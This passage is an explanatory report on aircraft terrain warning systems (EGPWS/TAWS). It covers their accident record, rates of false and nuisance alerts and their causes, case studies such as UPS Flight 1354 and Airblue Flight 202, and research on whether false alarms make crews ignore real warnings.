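The 60 million flights with EGPWS therefore support an upper limit of one accident in 20 million flights. This does not confirm Honeywell's estimate of one in 30 million, which would take 90 million flights without an accident. AIN concluded that the system was doing better than advertised. However, at Honeywell's estimated rate, 60 million flights would produce two accidents on average, and there would still be about a one in seven chance of none.

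Luck is a much worse explanation for the absence of accidents if EGPWS was no better than GPWS. At the GPWS rate of one accident in 3 million flights, the same aircraft should have had about 20 accidents, and the chance of having none is about two in a billion. Pilots reported dozens of near misses, which is at least consistent with 20 expected accidents.

But the rule of three only accounts for luck, and it would give the same answer if the equipped aircraft had been safer for some reason other than EGPWS. Suppose that, with GPWS alone, they would have had only a third of the usual accidents. They should still have had six or seven in 60 million flights, and the chance of none would be about one in 800. For no accidents to be unsurprising without any benefit from EGPWS, they would have needed to be nearly seven times safer than other aircraft with GPWS. Careful operators and better navigation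 might explain part of such a difference, but probably not all of it. This is the best statistical evidence that TAWS itself prevented accidents, though it still relies on Honeywell's estimate for GPWS.

Potter's claim of a perfect US record is harder to assess because he doesn't give the number of flights. US airlines were making more than 20 million flights a year at the time, so they would have made well over 20 million in the 14 months between the deadline and the report. Those months alone would support an upper limit of only about one accident in 8 million flights.

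The calculation also assumes that every flight carries the same, independent risk. Shared errors in a terrain database break this assumption. During early flight tests over the Cascade Mountains in Washington State, Honeywell's pilots found a mountain that was 1,000 feet higher than the database listed. Millions of safe flights elsewhere would not have revealed that error. A record from the early 2000s also can't establish how well TAWS works when satellite signals are jammed or faked, which IATA describes as a growing problem.

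Boeing's count for 2016 to 2025 provides a longer record, from a time when nearly all large jets had terrain warnings. It includes one fatal CFIT accident in 285 million departures. For one accident instead of none, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, which gives an upper limit of about one fatal CFIT accident in 60 million departures. This limit reflects the combined effect of all improvements in jet safety, including TAWS.

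### UPS Flight 1354

The perfect US record ended no later than August 14, 2013, when UPS Flight 1354, an Airbus A300 cargo aircraft, crashed short of the runway at Birmingham, Alabama, killing both pilots. The aircraft had a working Honeywell EGPWS, and the NTSB classified the accident as CFIT. Equipped aircraft had already crashed outside the United States after crews ignored or silenced their warnings, but the crew of Flight 1354 responded to theirs.

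The flight arrived before dawn, while the airport's longest runway was closed. The other runway had no glideslope beam, so the crew planned to follow a descent path calculated by the flight management computer. According to the NTSB's *Crash During a Nighttime Nonprecision Instrument Approach to Landing* (2014), they left an outdated leg in the computer's flight plan, which made the path meaningless. When the autopilot did not follow the path, the captain set a fixed rate of descent instead and raised it to 1,500 feet per minute. The crew were not supposed to go below 1,200 feet above sea level until they could see the runway. Neither pilot called out that altitude, and the aircraft descended through it in cloud.

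At about 250 feet above the ground, the EGPWS sounded its "sink rate" caution, and the captain began to reduce the descent. About three and a half seconds later the captain reported the runway in sight, and the first officer confirmed it. The aircraft was still heading for a point about a nautical mile short of the runway, and it hit trees about five seconds after the crew first saw the runway. Reuters' *Doomed UPS plane lacked warning software update (NTSB)* (2014) reported that the "too low, terrain" alert came one second after the first impact.

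The terrain warning system worked as designed, but its software was old. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014) reports that it lacked version 218 or later. Version 218, released in 2003, brought the terrain clearance floor closer to the runway. The update was free, according to AIN's *UPS Addresses Lessons Learned from Birmingham Accident* (2014), and would have triggered the "too low, terrain" warning 6.5 seconds earlier.

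That would have put the alert about five and a half seconds before the aircraft hit the trees, and roughly three seconds after "sink rate". Studies cited by IATA found that alerts in the last five seconds come too late for an effective response, so this one would have come just before that window. AIN's *NTSB Points To Unstable Approach in UPS A300 Crash* (2014) reports that Robert Sumwalt, a member of the NTSB's board, said the alert would also have come 150 feet higher, but doubted that it would have prevented the crash, given how fast the aircraft was descending. The NTSB formally found that the effect is unknown, because nobody can determine how aggressively the pilots would have reacted.

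The captain's mild response to "sink rate" followed the aircraft's operating manual, although UPS's training guide advised a more cautious one. A crew might reasonably treat a caution as a first notice and expect a stronger warning if the danger grows. The NTSB found that TAWS cannot always give a caution and then a warning before impact, particularly near a runway. It asked the FAA to tell operators about this limitation and to improve TAWS standards for aircraft near an airport and set up for landing.

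UPS had also not activated two simpler aids. The EGPWS could announce when the aircraft passed 500 feet above the ground, and another onboard computer could call out the minimum altitude. The NTSB concluded that such a callout could have made the crew aware of how low they were in time to stop the descent.

One crash barely weakens the statistical case for TAWS. At 20 million US airline flights a year, Honeywell's estimate of one accident in 30 million flights implies about five accidents in the seven years after Potter's report. But the estimate gives a single accident rate for all aircraft with EGPWS, even though they run different software and their crews follow different procedures. More than a decade after the Birmingham crash, IATA still lists out-of-date EGPWS software and terrain databases as a safety issue, and its audits now check whether airlines keep them current.

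## How often are terrain warnings false, and why?

On airliners in the 2000s, terrain warnings were rare, but unwanted ones were several times as common as genuine ones. Accident records don't show how often a warning sounds when nothing is wrong.

The best-known count is in *Avoidance of Controlled Flight into Terrain (CFIT)* (2007), a notice to airlines from the UK aviation regulator, the CAA. It covers April 2005 to March 2006 and includes only "hard" warnings, such as "pull up", not cautions. The CAA estimated that the UK fleet could expect about 26 hard warnings per million flights, with about seven false or nuisance warnings for each genuine one. At this rate, a pilot who made 500 flights a year would get one hard warning about every 77 years.

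The CAA used recordings of routine flights, which airlines analyse for safety, and the reports that crews must file after certain incidents. The recordings covered 37% of flights and contained 54 hard warnings, of which 12 were genuine, or 3.5 unwanted warnings for each genuine one. The ratio of seven unwanted warnings to one genuine comes from both sources together, so the crews' reports must have contained a larger share of unwanted warnings. Perhaps crews were readier to report a faulty system than a warning that their own flying had caused. Chance alone is a poor explanation for the difference, because a sample of 54 warnings is compatible with a genuine share of about 13% to 35%, and seven to one means 12.5%, just below that range.

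The CAA suspected that crews were failing to report some warnings and misreporting others, and its own figures support this. If the 54 warnings recorded in 37% of flights amounted to 26 per million flights, UK airlines would have made about 5.6 million flights that year. That seems far too many, so the true rate of hard warnings was probably higher.

Someone also has to decide which warnings were genuine. The CAA's notice lists several contributory factors, including crews lowering the landing gear or flaps late. The list comes straight after the unwanted warnings, but Flight International's *Nuisance warnings could deter quick response by pilots* gave these factors as causes of the genuine ones. Both readings are understandable, because a crew with the gear still up at 400 feet have made the mistake the warning is meant to catch, even if they can see the runway and are about to lower the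 gear. A reader's letter in AeroSafety World, *TAWS/EGPWS Misunderstandings* (2006), complained that many flight-data analysts were "writing off" EGPWS warnings as faults without justification. If the letter was right, counts like the CAA's overstate how often warnings are false.

Honeywell's count was higher. FlightGlobal reported that the company had analysed 500,000 flights by large commercial aircraft in 2005 and found that airlines might expect up to 60 warnings per million departures, or only about 30 in a sample of that size. Bateman did not dispute the British figure but argued that existing remedies could largely fix the problem. About two-thirds of unwanted warnings came from database errors, and Honeywell supplied corrected databases for free.

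### What set off the alerts

Honeywell later examined records from more than 18 million flights between 1997 and mid-2012. Darby (2012) explains in *À la Mode* that each EGPWS stores the flight path from 20 seconds before an alert to 10 seconds after it. IATA published Honeywell's breakdown of the causes but did not verify the data. The table covers alerts from the look-ahead function and the terrain clearance floors. Its last column separates false alerts from nuisance alerts.

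| Cause | Share of alerts | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Runway missing from the database | 44% | False |
| Wrong position from the flight management computer ("map shift") | 13% | False |
| Manoeuvring close to terrain in visual flight | 12% | Nuisance |
| Altimeter set to read zero on the runway, no geometric altitude | 9% | False |
| Terrain data too coarse | 7% | False |
| Error in the terrain data | 5% | False |
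| Satellite positioning anomaly | 3% | False |
| Error in the runway data | 3% | False |
| Premature descent, or flight towards terrain or an obstacle | 2% | Genuine |
| Altimeter error | 1% | False |
| Other | 1% | Unclear |

On these figures, about 85% of the alerts were false, with shortcomings in the database alone accounting for 59%, and 2% were genuine. A chart in the RETRE Conference's *Progress of CFIT Task Force* (2009), a set of British slides, similarly attributes 62.3% of TAWS warnings to database errors and classes 2.5% as valid. The slides cite no source, and the data may also come from Honeywell, so they are weak confirmation.

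Honeywell's 2% is far below the CAA's 12.5% or 22%, partly because it includes cautions and covers airlines all over the world, some with very old databases. The line between genuine and nuisance alerts is also uncertain. The stored records contain no date, time or weather, so Honeywell's analysts could not know directly whether a crew had the terrain in sight. But even if every alert in the "visual flight" row were genuine, the genuine share would be only 14%.

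Position errors have several causes. According to Airbus' *Terrain Awareness and Warning Systems Operations Based on GPS Data*, badly aligned inertial sensors, faulty radio beacons and wrong pressure settings caused spurious alerts that led crews to abandon approaches unnecessarily. Bateman (2008) reports in *Indispensable Upgrades* that some countries also published coordinates that did not match the reference system in the TAWS database.

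The older modes also gave false alerts. According to Darby, 57% of Mode 4 alerts were false, mainly because of wrong radio altimeter readings or failed landing gear and flap switches. Some newer Boeing 737s calculate their own glideslope signal. At Kos and Madeira, this signal was wrong and set off Mode 5 alerts on aircraft that were correctly lined up with the runway. Almost all Mode 3 alerts came from aircraft circling an airport, typically on training flights, because the system could still be in take-off mode when the aircraft began to descend.

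### Why a rare hazard makes most warnings wrong

The formula for precision comes from Bayes' rule. Let H mean that a flight meets the hazard and A that the monitor gives an alert. The chance that an alert is right is then

P(H given A) = P(A given H) × P(H) / P(A)

An alert can come from a dangerous flight or a harmless one, so

P(A) = P(A given H) × P(H) + P(A given not H) × P(not H)

P(H) is the base rate, P(A given H) is the recall, and P(A given not H) is the false-positive rate. Substituting the second line into the first gives the formula.

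For half the warnings to be right, the two terms in P(A) must be equal:

recall × base rate = false-positive rate × (1 − base rate)

The CAA's estimates imply that about 3 flights in a million meet the hazard. For half of its warnings to be correct, a monitor that catches all of these flights can give false warnings on only about 3 in a million harmless flights.

| Unwanted warnings per million harmless flights | Precision with 3 hazards per million flights |
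|---|---|
| 1 | 75% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 23 (the CAA's estimate) | 12% |
| 1,000 (0.1%) | 0.3% |
| 10,000 (1%) | 0.03% |

The requirement is even stricter for each check. If a system checked the path once a second during a two-hour flight, it would make 7,200 checks. To give 3 unwanted warnings per million flights, it could start a new unwanted warning on only about one check in 2.4 billion.

If 3 flights per million face a real hazard and 23 per million get an unwanted warning, raising recall from 90% to 100% lifts precision by only one percentage point. Precision also falls as flying gets safer. If better navigation cut the hazard from 3 flights per million to 1, and the monitor stayed the same, precision would fall from 12% to 4%. A monitor with low precision can therefore still be valuable, although the low precision may affect how crews treat the next warning.

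The base rate of 3 per million is rough because it is calculated from the warnings. It leaves out any flight that met the hazard without a warning, so we can't use these data to measure the monitor's recall. Some crews who received genuine warnings would also have noticed the danger themselves, so not all of those flights would have crashed without TAWS. Honeywell estimated that aircraft with no warning system had one CFIT accident per million flights. If that rate applied to the UK fleet, about one hard warning in 26 would have prevented a crash.

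### The threshold and the horizon

Some invented figures show how the threshold and the horizon trade unwanted alerts against misses and late warnings. Harmless flights will clear a ridge by 1,000 feet, and dangerous ones are heading straight for its crest. The monitor forecasts the clearance, but pilots may turn or level off and winds may change, so the forecast has a typical error (a standard deviation) of 10 feet for each second it looks ahead. That is 300 feet at 30 seconds and 600 feet at 60. If the errors follow a bell curve, a single forecast gives these results:

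| Horizon | Alert if forecast clearance is below | Harmless flights flagged | Dangerous flights caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 200 ft | 0.4% | 75% |
| 30 s | 350 ft | 1.5% | 88% |
| 30 s | 600 ft | 9% | 98% |
| 60 s | 350 ft | 14% | 72% |

At 30 seconds, a larger required clearance catches more dangerous flights but also flags more harmless ones. With the same 350-foot requirement, the 60-second forecast misses more dangerous flights and flags more harmless ones, because its larger errors make the two harder to tell apart. However, it can warn the crew earlier. A real monitor also repeats the forecast as the aircraft gets closer, so it will probably catch at 40 or 30 seconds a dangerous flight that it missed at 60, but each repeat adds another chance of a false alarm.

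European certification guidance from EASA advises designers to have the system search a narrower strip than the airspace that approach procedures protect, explicitly to prevent nuisance alerts. Smaller clearances near the runway also reduce nuisance alerts, but they reduce protection too. In September 2006 a Mexicana Airbus A319 descending towards Zacatecas, Mexico, clipped power lines 0.6 nautical miles from the runway, and the crew got no alert. FlightGlobal reported that the aircraft had older software, whose clearance floor began one nautical mile from the runway. Bateman calculated that, in what appears to be the same incident, current software and direct satellite positioning would have given the crew more than 30 seconds of warning.

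Sometimes no setting can separate safe flights from dangerous ones. After an aircraft crashed on approach to Lockhart River in Australia, investigators from the ATSB, the national transport safety bureau, simulated the GPWS on the published approach. They predicted that even a flight following the approach exactly would trigger Mode 2 warnings, which sound when an aircraft is closing on terrain too fast. Several crews later reported such alerts at roughly the place where the aircraft had crashed. A less sensitive Mode 2 would have spared these crews the alerts, but it could also have silenced the warning for an aircraft that really was too low.

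More accurate information eases the trade-off. In the invented example, halving the forecast error to 5 feet per second would let the monitor do as well looking 60 seconds ahead as it previously did at 30. Most of the remedies that worked on airliners also improved the accuracy of the information, and the rest moved the aircraft away from the terrain.

### What reduced unwanted alerts

The simplest remedy is to keep the database current, since a runway missing from it was the largest single cause of false warnings. In 2008 Bateman wrote that many airlines had never updated theirs. Honeywell now releases a new version every 56 days, but IATA's *EGPWS Database Safety Risk Assessment* (2022) notes that a state may still be late to publish a change at an airport, the manufacturer late to release it, or the airline late to install it.

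Direct satellite positioning and geometric altitude deal with the map shifts and altimeter errors that accounted for almost a quarter of the alerts in Honeywell's breakdown. In 2008, more than half of the 18,000 large jets with EGPWS still lacked a direct satellite feed.

The 2003 software mainly reduced Mode 2 alerts. Darby reports that 98% of these alerts came from aircraft that had older software or lacked satellite positioning or geometric altitude. How much higher their alert rate was than that of other aircraft depends on their share of flights. If they made 90% of the flights, their rate was about five times as high, and if they made 75%, about 16 times. According to a later review of airline data from Latin America and the Caribbean, published by ICAO, nuisance Mode 2 alerts on landing "would essentially disappear" with the newer software.

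Bateman put the rate for aircraft with all the recommended equipment at less than one unwanted alert per 20,000 flights, or 50 per million. That upper limit is about twice the CAA's figure for unwanted hard warnings, but Bateman's figure probably includes cautions, so the two can't be compared to measure the improvement.

New equipment does not help if controllers routinely send aircraft close to hills. In 2007, the FAA and a group of airlines began studying unexplained alerts at several US airports in mountainous terrain. *Preventive Fusion (Expanded Version)* (Rosenkrans) describes how analysts laid recorded flight paths over radar tracks and terrain maps. They found that controllers had given some crews sharp turns and steep descents, and that aircraft had dropped below the minimum vectoring altitude, the lowest altitude a controller may assign in a given area. *Common Cause* (Rosenkrans,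 2009) reports that some of these minimum altitudes were badly designed, which no airline could have discovered from its own data.

The FAA began correcting the altitudes. It also tested an approach at Oakland, California, based on area navigation, in which the aircraft follows a precise, repeatable route around the high ground instead of a controller's instructions. An FAA official forecast that these changes, together with new software and satellite receivers, could eliminate more than 98% of such alerts. Bateman objected that the flight data did not include each aircraft's software version, database or position source. Without this information, the analysts could not tell how many alerts better equipment alone would have prevented.

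The follow-up was encouraging but does not test the forecast. In the year to August 2014, 32 US airports still had more than 5 TAWS warnings per 100,000 flights, according to CAST's *TAWS and RNAV Visual or Other Procedures* (2018). CAST planned to continue until every airport had fewer than three warnings, or a rate below 5 per 100,000, in two successive reviews. It closed the project in August 2017 because warnings had decreased at all the monitored airports, but did not report by how much. Airlines were also updating their equipment over the same period. The airports were on the list because they had just had an unusually bad year, so some would probably have improved by chance.

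### False satellite signals

Direct satellite positioning has since become a source of false alerts too. Spoofing transmitters broadcast imitation satellite signals that make receivers calculate the wrong position or time. EASA lists spurious TAWS alerts among the common symptoms of spoofing. Hunt's *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* reports such warnings on flights at safe altitudes near conflict zones in the Middle East and around the Baltic and Black Seas.

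A working group on GPS spoofing, whose findings ICAO published, reported that the terrain warning system does not work correctly after spoofing, even once satellite coverage returns. The group called the number of false alerts "astounding" and ranked the system's degraded performance as its greatest safety concern. OPSGROUP's *GPS Spoofing Risk changes, grows* describes false alerts as routine, sometimes occurring hours after the spoofing.

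Satellite anomalies caused only 3% of the alerts in Honeywell's records, which end in 2012. A map shift usually affects one aircraft, but a spoofing transmitter can mislead many aircraft at once, including those whose airlines followed all the equipment advice.

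## Do false warnings make crews ignore real ones?

False warnings can make crews ignore real ones, and the effect is probably strongest where the same pilots hear false warnings repeatedly. An airline pilot may go a whole career without a "pull up" warning. Airline crews who failed to respond to one often had other problems. Some were lost or absorbed in another task, and some first officers did not overrule a captain.

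According to AOPA, the first GPWS units gave so many false warnings that crews tended to ignore them or wasted time deciding whether they were valid. The CAA's *Human factors in accidents due to controlled flight into the ground* (1985) took it as accepted that pilots would always react properly if false and nuisance warnings stayed rare, but presented no experiment to support this.

The accidents in the same paper suggest a different problem, which is that crews may respond to a warning but do too little. Of 17 airliners that flew into high ground between 1976 and 1981, four were known to have a working GPWS. One crew responded correctly, but the warning came only six seconds before impact. Another had 27 seconds. They added power but turned without climbing, and the warning stopped as they crossed a valley, shortly before they hit the far side. A third crew had 13 seconds, stopped their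 descent and flew level until a wing clipped a mountain top. The CAA had too little information to judge the fourth crew's response. None of the other three ignored the warning, and the CAA thought an immediate climb would have saved one of the two crews that did too little and might have saved the other.

### How often do crews respond?

IATA's analysis of CFIT accidents from 2008 to 2017 found that the crew did not respond adequately to the terrain warning in about 24 of 51 accidents and incidents (47%).

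The sample consists of flights that had already gone wrong, so it does not show that crews mishandle half of all warnings. Suppose 1,000 crews receive a genuine warning and 24 respond poorly. All 24 end up in an accident or a reported incident, and so do 27 of the 976 crews who respond well, because their warnings came too late. An investigator who studies those 51 cases will find a poor response in 47% of them, although only 2.4% of the 1,000 crews responded poorly.

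IATA's earlier study, *CFIT* (2016), examined nine of the 67 CFIT accidents in its database for 2005 to 2014, chosen because their reports were in English and detailed enough. In three of the nine, IATA dismissed the state of the warning system's software and data as a factor because the pilots had not followed the required procedures. In another, an older GPWS first sounded 4.1 seconds before impact, too late for any response to help. With only nine accidents, replacing one or two of them would noticeably change the share of poor responses.

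In the NASA study *Analysis of alerting system failures in commercial aviation accidents*, Mumaw looked at what crews did after an alert. Twelve of the accidents and serious incidents in the study involved flight too close to the ground. In four of them, no alert sounded. In five, the crew kept flying towards the terrain while the alert was active, and in three, the crew seemed aware of the alert but responded inadequately.

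Mumaw suggests that the five crews who flew on may have been concentrating so hard on something else that they did not take in the alarm, which psychologists call inattentional deafness. On a flight recorder, this looks the same as distrust. Fewer false alarms would help a pilot who hears the warning and doubts it, but might do nothing for one who never notices it. Mumaw also points out that accident reports cannot show how often crews handle alerts well.

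The UK study of 2005–06 did include uneventful flights. According to Flight International, crews reacted well within the expected time to all 12 genuine hard warnings in the study's flight recordings. This is the best evidence that airline crews can keep responding to a warning that is usually wrong. But with only 12 warnings, there would be about a 7% chance of seeing no late reactions even if one crew in five normally reacted too late. The incident reports that crews filed separately did not include reaction times.

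Honeywell had far more data, but they are harder to interpret. Darby reports that Yasuo Ishihara, a Honeywell engineer, counted it as a response when the aircraft's nose rose by more than 1.4 degrees after an alert. The most common response time was two seconds. This is close to the one second that manufacturers assume when they test a TAWS against past accidents, and within the three seconds that the FAA allows in its calculation for descending flight.

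These times cover only alerts that pilots responded to, and the recording stops after ten seconds. A crew who spent 12 seconds discussing the alert before climbing would count as not having responded. The measure can also count raising the nose for a normal landing as a response to the alert. Two-thirds of Mode 1 alerts, the ones for descending too fast, came below 200 feet. At 150 feet, an aircraft descending at 1,200 feet per minute is less than eight seconds from the ground, so its pilot is about to raise the nose anyway.

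Pilots responded to "pull up" about as often and as quickly as to "terrain, terrain" and "too low, terrain", although Ishihara had expected more frequent and faster responses to "pull up" than to the milder alerts. One explanation is that pilots don't distinguish between cautions and warnings as the designers intended. Another is that many alerts came in clear daylight, when the crew could see the ground and standard procedures did not require a response. The records omit the weather, so they can't show which explanation is right.

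Honeywell's records show that many crews had little to check an alert against. Before 65% of the look-ahead alerts, neither pilot had selected the terrain display, according to IATA. In cloud, a crew without the display would have had to switch it on or find the high ground on a chart, while the aircraft kept flying towards that ground.

### Airblue Flight 202

On July 28, 2010, an Airbus A321 operated by the Pakistani airline Airblue hit the Margalla Hills while approaching Islamabad in poor weather. All 152 people on board died. IATA includes the accident in its 2016 study without naming the airline.

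The captain was circling to land on the opposite end of the runway, so the crew had to stay close to the airport and keep it in sight. The captain descended below the minimum altitude of 2,510 feet and flew too far out, towards the hills. Pakistan's investigators found that the captain had planned this route using navigation points that were not part of the approved procedure.

In the last 70 seconds, the EGPWS gave many alerts, including 15 "pull up" warnings. The first officer also warned the captain several times. The captain did not respond adequately, and the aircraft began to descend. IATA describes the captain as anxious, preoccupied and confused about the aircraft's position. The first officer clearly understood the danger but did not take the controls.

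Earlier false alarms do not explain this accident well. A captain who thought the warnings were false would have had a reason to stay on the planned route, but this captain was already struggling to control the aircraft's path. The captain's authority more likely explains the first officer's behavior. According to the Pakistani investigation, the captain had questioned and belittled the first officer early in the flight, and the first officer became submissive. A more accurate warning system would not have changed that, because the first officer already believed the warning.

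### The Sukhoi Superjet at Mount Salak

On May 9, 2012, a Sukhoi Superjet 100 on a demonstration flight for potential customers hit a near-vertical cliff on Mount Salak in Indonesia, killing all 45 people on board. The aircraft was in cloud at about 6,000 feet, and the crew did not know there were mountains nearby.

Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found that the TAWS first sounded 38 seconds before impact. It gave one "terrain ahead, pull up" warning and then six "avoid terrain" warnings. The captain assumed the terrain database was faulty and switched the warnings off. In a later simulation, the investigators found that the crew could have escaped if they had acted within 24 seconds of the first warning.

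Unlike the Airblue captain, this captain had a theory about the warning, and it was plausible. In Honeywell's records from other aircraft, database errors and omissions caused more than half of all look-ahead alerts. A pilot who knew such errors were common and believed the ground below was flat might well conclude that another error had caused this warning.

But the investigators did not show that earlier false alerts had led the captain to this view. They put more weight on the crew's ignorance of the terrain and on a long cockpit conversation with a potential customer, which distracted the captain from navigating. The captain already had a mistaken picture of the terrain, and then dismissed the one instrument that contradicted it by blaming the database. False alerts may have made that explanation easier to believe.

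### The 2015 crash in Alaska

On June 25, 2015, a DHC-3 Otter floatplane on a sightseeing tour hit a mountain near Ketchikan, Alaska. The crash killed the pilot and all eight passengers. The aircraft had a TAWS, but its alerts were switched off.

Nuisance alerts are a large part of the explanation here. US rules allowed such flights to operate by day at 500 feet above the ground if the pilot could see. But in level flight far from an airport, a TAWS must sound when clearance falls to 700 feet, so a pilot could obey every rule and still set off alerts for much of the flight. The FAA's *Terrain Awareness and Warning Systems (TAWS) Nuisance Alerts* (2023) describes how pilots in this position may silence the system and then lose sight of the ground when the weather suddenly worsens, so the alerts are off when they would be useful.

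The captain at Mount Salak heard a real warning and dismissed it, but this pilot heard nothing, because the decision to do without warnings came before there was any danger. A study of how pilots respond to alerts would miss this kind of failure.

The NTSB attributed the accident to the pilot's decision to continue into bad weather and to a company culture that tacitly endorsed such flights while tour operators competed for business. The silenced alerts did not lead the aircraft into cloud, but a working alert would have given the pilot a last chance to climb.

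The 2005 crash at Lockhart River is a more ambiguous case. The approach could set off GPWS warnings even when flown correctly, and the investigators thought the captain might have heard them there before, in clear weather. IATA uses the accident to argue that nuisance warnings condition pilots to expect and disregard alerts. But the cockpit voice recorder was not working, so nobody knows how the crew reacted. According to a simulation by the manufacturer, they would have heard a one-second alert about 25 seconds before impact and then nothing until the last five seconds. If they ignored the brief alert, previous nuisance warnings could explain why, but so could a heavy workload.

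### The cry-wolf experiments

Psychologists call the loss of response after false alarms the cry-wolf effect. Shlomo Breznitz's *Cry Wolf* (1984) supported it with experiments. The experimenter told participants that they would receive an electric shock, cancelled the threat, and later repeated it. Measurements such as heart rate showed that participants were less afraid the second time, so one false alarm could weaken the reaction to the next threat. But Breznitz mainly measured fear, and a trained pilot may pull up without feeling much fear.

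In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave participants a demanding task while alarms sounded, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About nine in ten participants roughly matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, so they responded to about half the alarms when half were true. Most of the rest responded to nearly all the alarms or nearly none.

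Matching is a poor strategy for terrain warnings. Let p be the chance that ignoring a warning leads to a crash, L the loss in a crash, and C the cost of an unnecessary climb. The crew should climb if

p × L > (1 − p) × C

By the earlier estimate, about one hard warning in 26 on UK airliners would have prevented a crash. At that rate, climbing is the better choice whenever a crash is more than 25 times as bad as an unnecessary climb. An unnecessary climb uses some fuel and requires a second approach, so the crew should respond every time unless they have better information. In clear daylight, a pilot may be able to see that the aircraft will pass well to the side of a hill, so the chance that the climb is needed is close to zero.

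Airline crews in the UK data responded well 12 times out of 12, which suggests that they did not match probabilities as the students did. If they had, they would have ignored most of the warnings, including most of the genuine ones. The stakes were higher than in a laboratory, and pilots are trained to respond. They also had far fewer chances to learn that the alarm was unreliable, since many UK airline pilots would never hear a hard warning, while students in such experiments hear many alarms in one session. The floatplane pilots in Alaska were much more like the students in this respect, because they could set off alerts on an ordinary working day.

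False alarms can also change what people do when no alarm is sounding. Researchers call acting on an alarm compliance, and trusting its silence reliance. A crew complies by climbing at a "pull up" warning, and relies on the system by checking their altitude less often because it is quiet. One theory was that compliance and reliance are independent, so that false alarms reduce only compliance and missed hazards reduce only reliance.

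Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested this theory in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007). They had 32 students perform a tracking task while watching for system failures, with an automated aid to alert them. For some students the aid tended to give false alarms, and for others it tended to miss failures. Misses appeared to affect only reliance, as the theory predicted. False alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, and harmed overall performance more than misses did.

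False alarms can make people trust the aid less even when it is silent. A student who has seen it make obvious mistakes may stop trusting it altogether and go back to checking the gauges, which takes attention away from the main task. Misses are harder to notice, since a person who isn't checking the gauges may never learn of them.

This counts against lowering the alert threshold to catch every hazard. It does not show that false alarms are worse than misses in an aircraft, where one miss can kill everyone on board. It could be useful for crews to rely somewhat less on the absence of a warning, since that does not prove they are safe. In April 2013, according to IATA, an airliner with a working EGPWS hit the sea just short of a runway without ever meeting the conditions for a terrain warning.

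### Air traffic controllers

The strongest evidence against a general cry-wolf effect comes from air traffic controllers at work. They have a conflict alert, a look-ahead monitor that projects aircraft paths and warns if two aircraft will come too close. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (2009), Wickens, Rice and colleagues analysed the recorded flight paths around 495 alerts at five US control centres and worked out which alerts were true and how the controllers had acted.

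Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, ranging from 28% to 58% across centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that they ignored more true alerts or responded more slowly. Most of the alerts they left unanswered needed no action. Controllers also often changed an aircraft's path before the alert sounded.

A low response rate is not enough to show that false alarms have made people complacent. If half the alerts are false, an expert who could distinguish them perfectly would respond to only half. A student who responded to half the alerts at random would have the same response rate, but would miss about half of the real ones.

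Controllers can make this distinction because they are already watching the traffic on a screen, so an alert mostly confirms or corrects a judgement they have already made. Pilots in clear daylight are in a similar position. A crew in cloud who do not know about the mountain have no comparable picture, and if they try to sort true alerts from false ones, they will rely on the same mistaken beliefs that brought them there. The study also covered only five centres, and its alerts were right much more often than the UK's terrain warnings.

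### Respond first, diagnose later

At night or in cloud, IATA tells crews to respond to both cautions and warnings immediately, without first diagnosing the cause. The pilot applies maximum thrust, disconnects the autopilot, pitches up for the best climb, and keeps climbing until the warning stops and the flight is safe. In clear daylight, the crew should correct the flight path until the alert stops or they are sure the path is safe.

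The second condition matters because a warning can stop when the aircraft passes over a valley, as happened in one of the accidents in the CAA's 1985 paper.

The US National Business Aviation Association (NBAA) gives crews more discretion. Its recommended procedure, as described in 2026, is to act immediately on a warning but evaluate a caution before deciding whether to do anything. This could reduce unnecessary manoeuvres, but the NTSB found after the crash of UPS Flight 1354 that a crew near a runway who wait for a warning may not hear it in time.

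The accidents are good evidence that an immediate climb works. The Superjet's crew had 24 seconds to start one. But the accidents aren't evidence that a rule will make crews climb, because these crews had procedures too.

After its 2005–06 study, the CAA recommended a simulator exercise in which pilots deliberately fly on through the "terrain" alert in good visibility, Flight International reported. The exercise is meant to correct the belief that there is still time to check before responding, by showing pilots how close the ground is when "pull up" sounds. But it could also give them practice in flying through an alert, so instructors would need to follow it with practice in responding at once.

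Yeates (2025), in *Controlled Flight Into Terrain*, a presentation for IATA, likewise tells airlines to train crews to respond to warnings and to use recorded flight data to check whether they do. Neither the CAA nor Yeates offers a before-and-after comparison showing that training improved responses. Airlines could make one from the recorded data if they separated alerts in cloud or darkness from those in clear daylight.

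Training pilots when to respond would not have been enough on the Airblue flight, where one pilot already knew what to do. For such cases, IATA recommends giving the pilot who is not flying the authority to order a go-around, or to take control in an emergency. In several of the accidents it studied, the first officer realised the aircraft was about to hit the ground when the captain apparently did not.

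### The switch that silences the alerts

Banning pilots from ever switching off terrain alerts would bring back false alerts at runways missing from the database. But a pilot who switches the alerts off every day may come to see doing so as routine.

In its 2023 notice, the FAA warned operators about this complacency and asked them to review how they train pilots to use the switch. The notice followed an NTSB recommendation about flights in mountainous terrain at heights where a TAWS normally sounds. In *Don't Mute Aural TAWS Alerts, FAA Warns Pilots*, Walsh used the 2015 crash to summarise the notice for private pilots. But the notice is only advisory, and it does not limit when pilots may use the switch.

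Training also doesn't remove the nuisance alerts that lead pilots to silence the system. If a pilot can fly legally at 500 feet and the alert sounds at 700, even a trained pilot must either tolerate constant alerts or remember to switch them back on just as the weather gets worse and the workload rises. After the 2015 crash, the NTSB also asked the FAA to find ways to give these aircraft effective terrain protection with fewer nuisance alerts. IATA concluded that existing systems do not suit visual flying in the mountains and asked manufacturers to develop better ones. Improving the systems is more promising than training because it removes the reason for silencing them.

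### Asking the pilots

Terrain accidents involving 38 business jets and turboprops killed 114 people between 2017 and 2025, according to the NBAA (2026). In March 2026 the association announced a survey to find out why pilots do not respond to terrain alerts in time.

Richard Meikle, who leads the association's working group on CFIT, said that response rates in the industry data were "generally quite poor". He added that they did not seem to depend on whether crews were in cloud or clear air, in darkness or daylight, or over mountains or flat land. If he is right, this undermines the most reassuring explanation of Honeywell's data, that pilots mostly leave alerts unanswered when they can see the ground. Crews who judged alerts by looking outside should respond much more often at night. But the NBAA did not publish the rates, so readers cannot tell how small the difference was.

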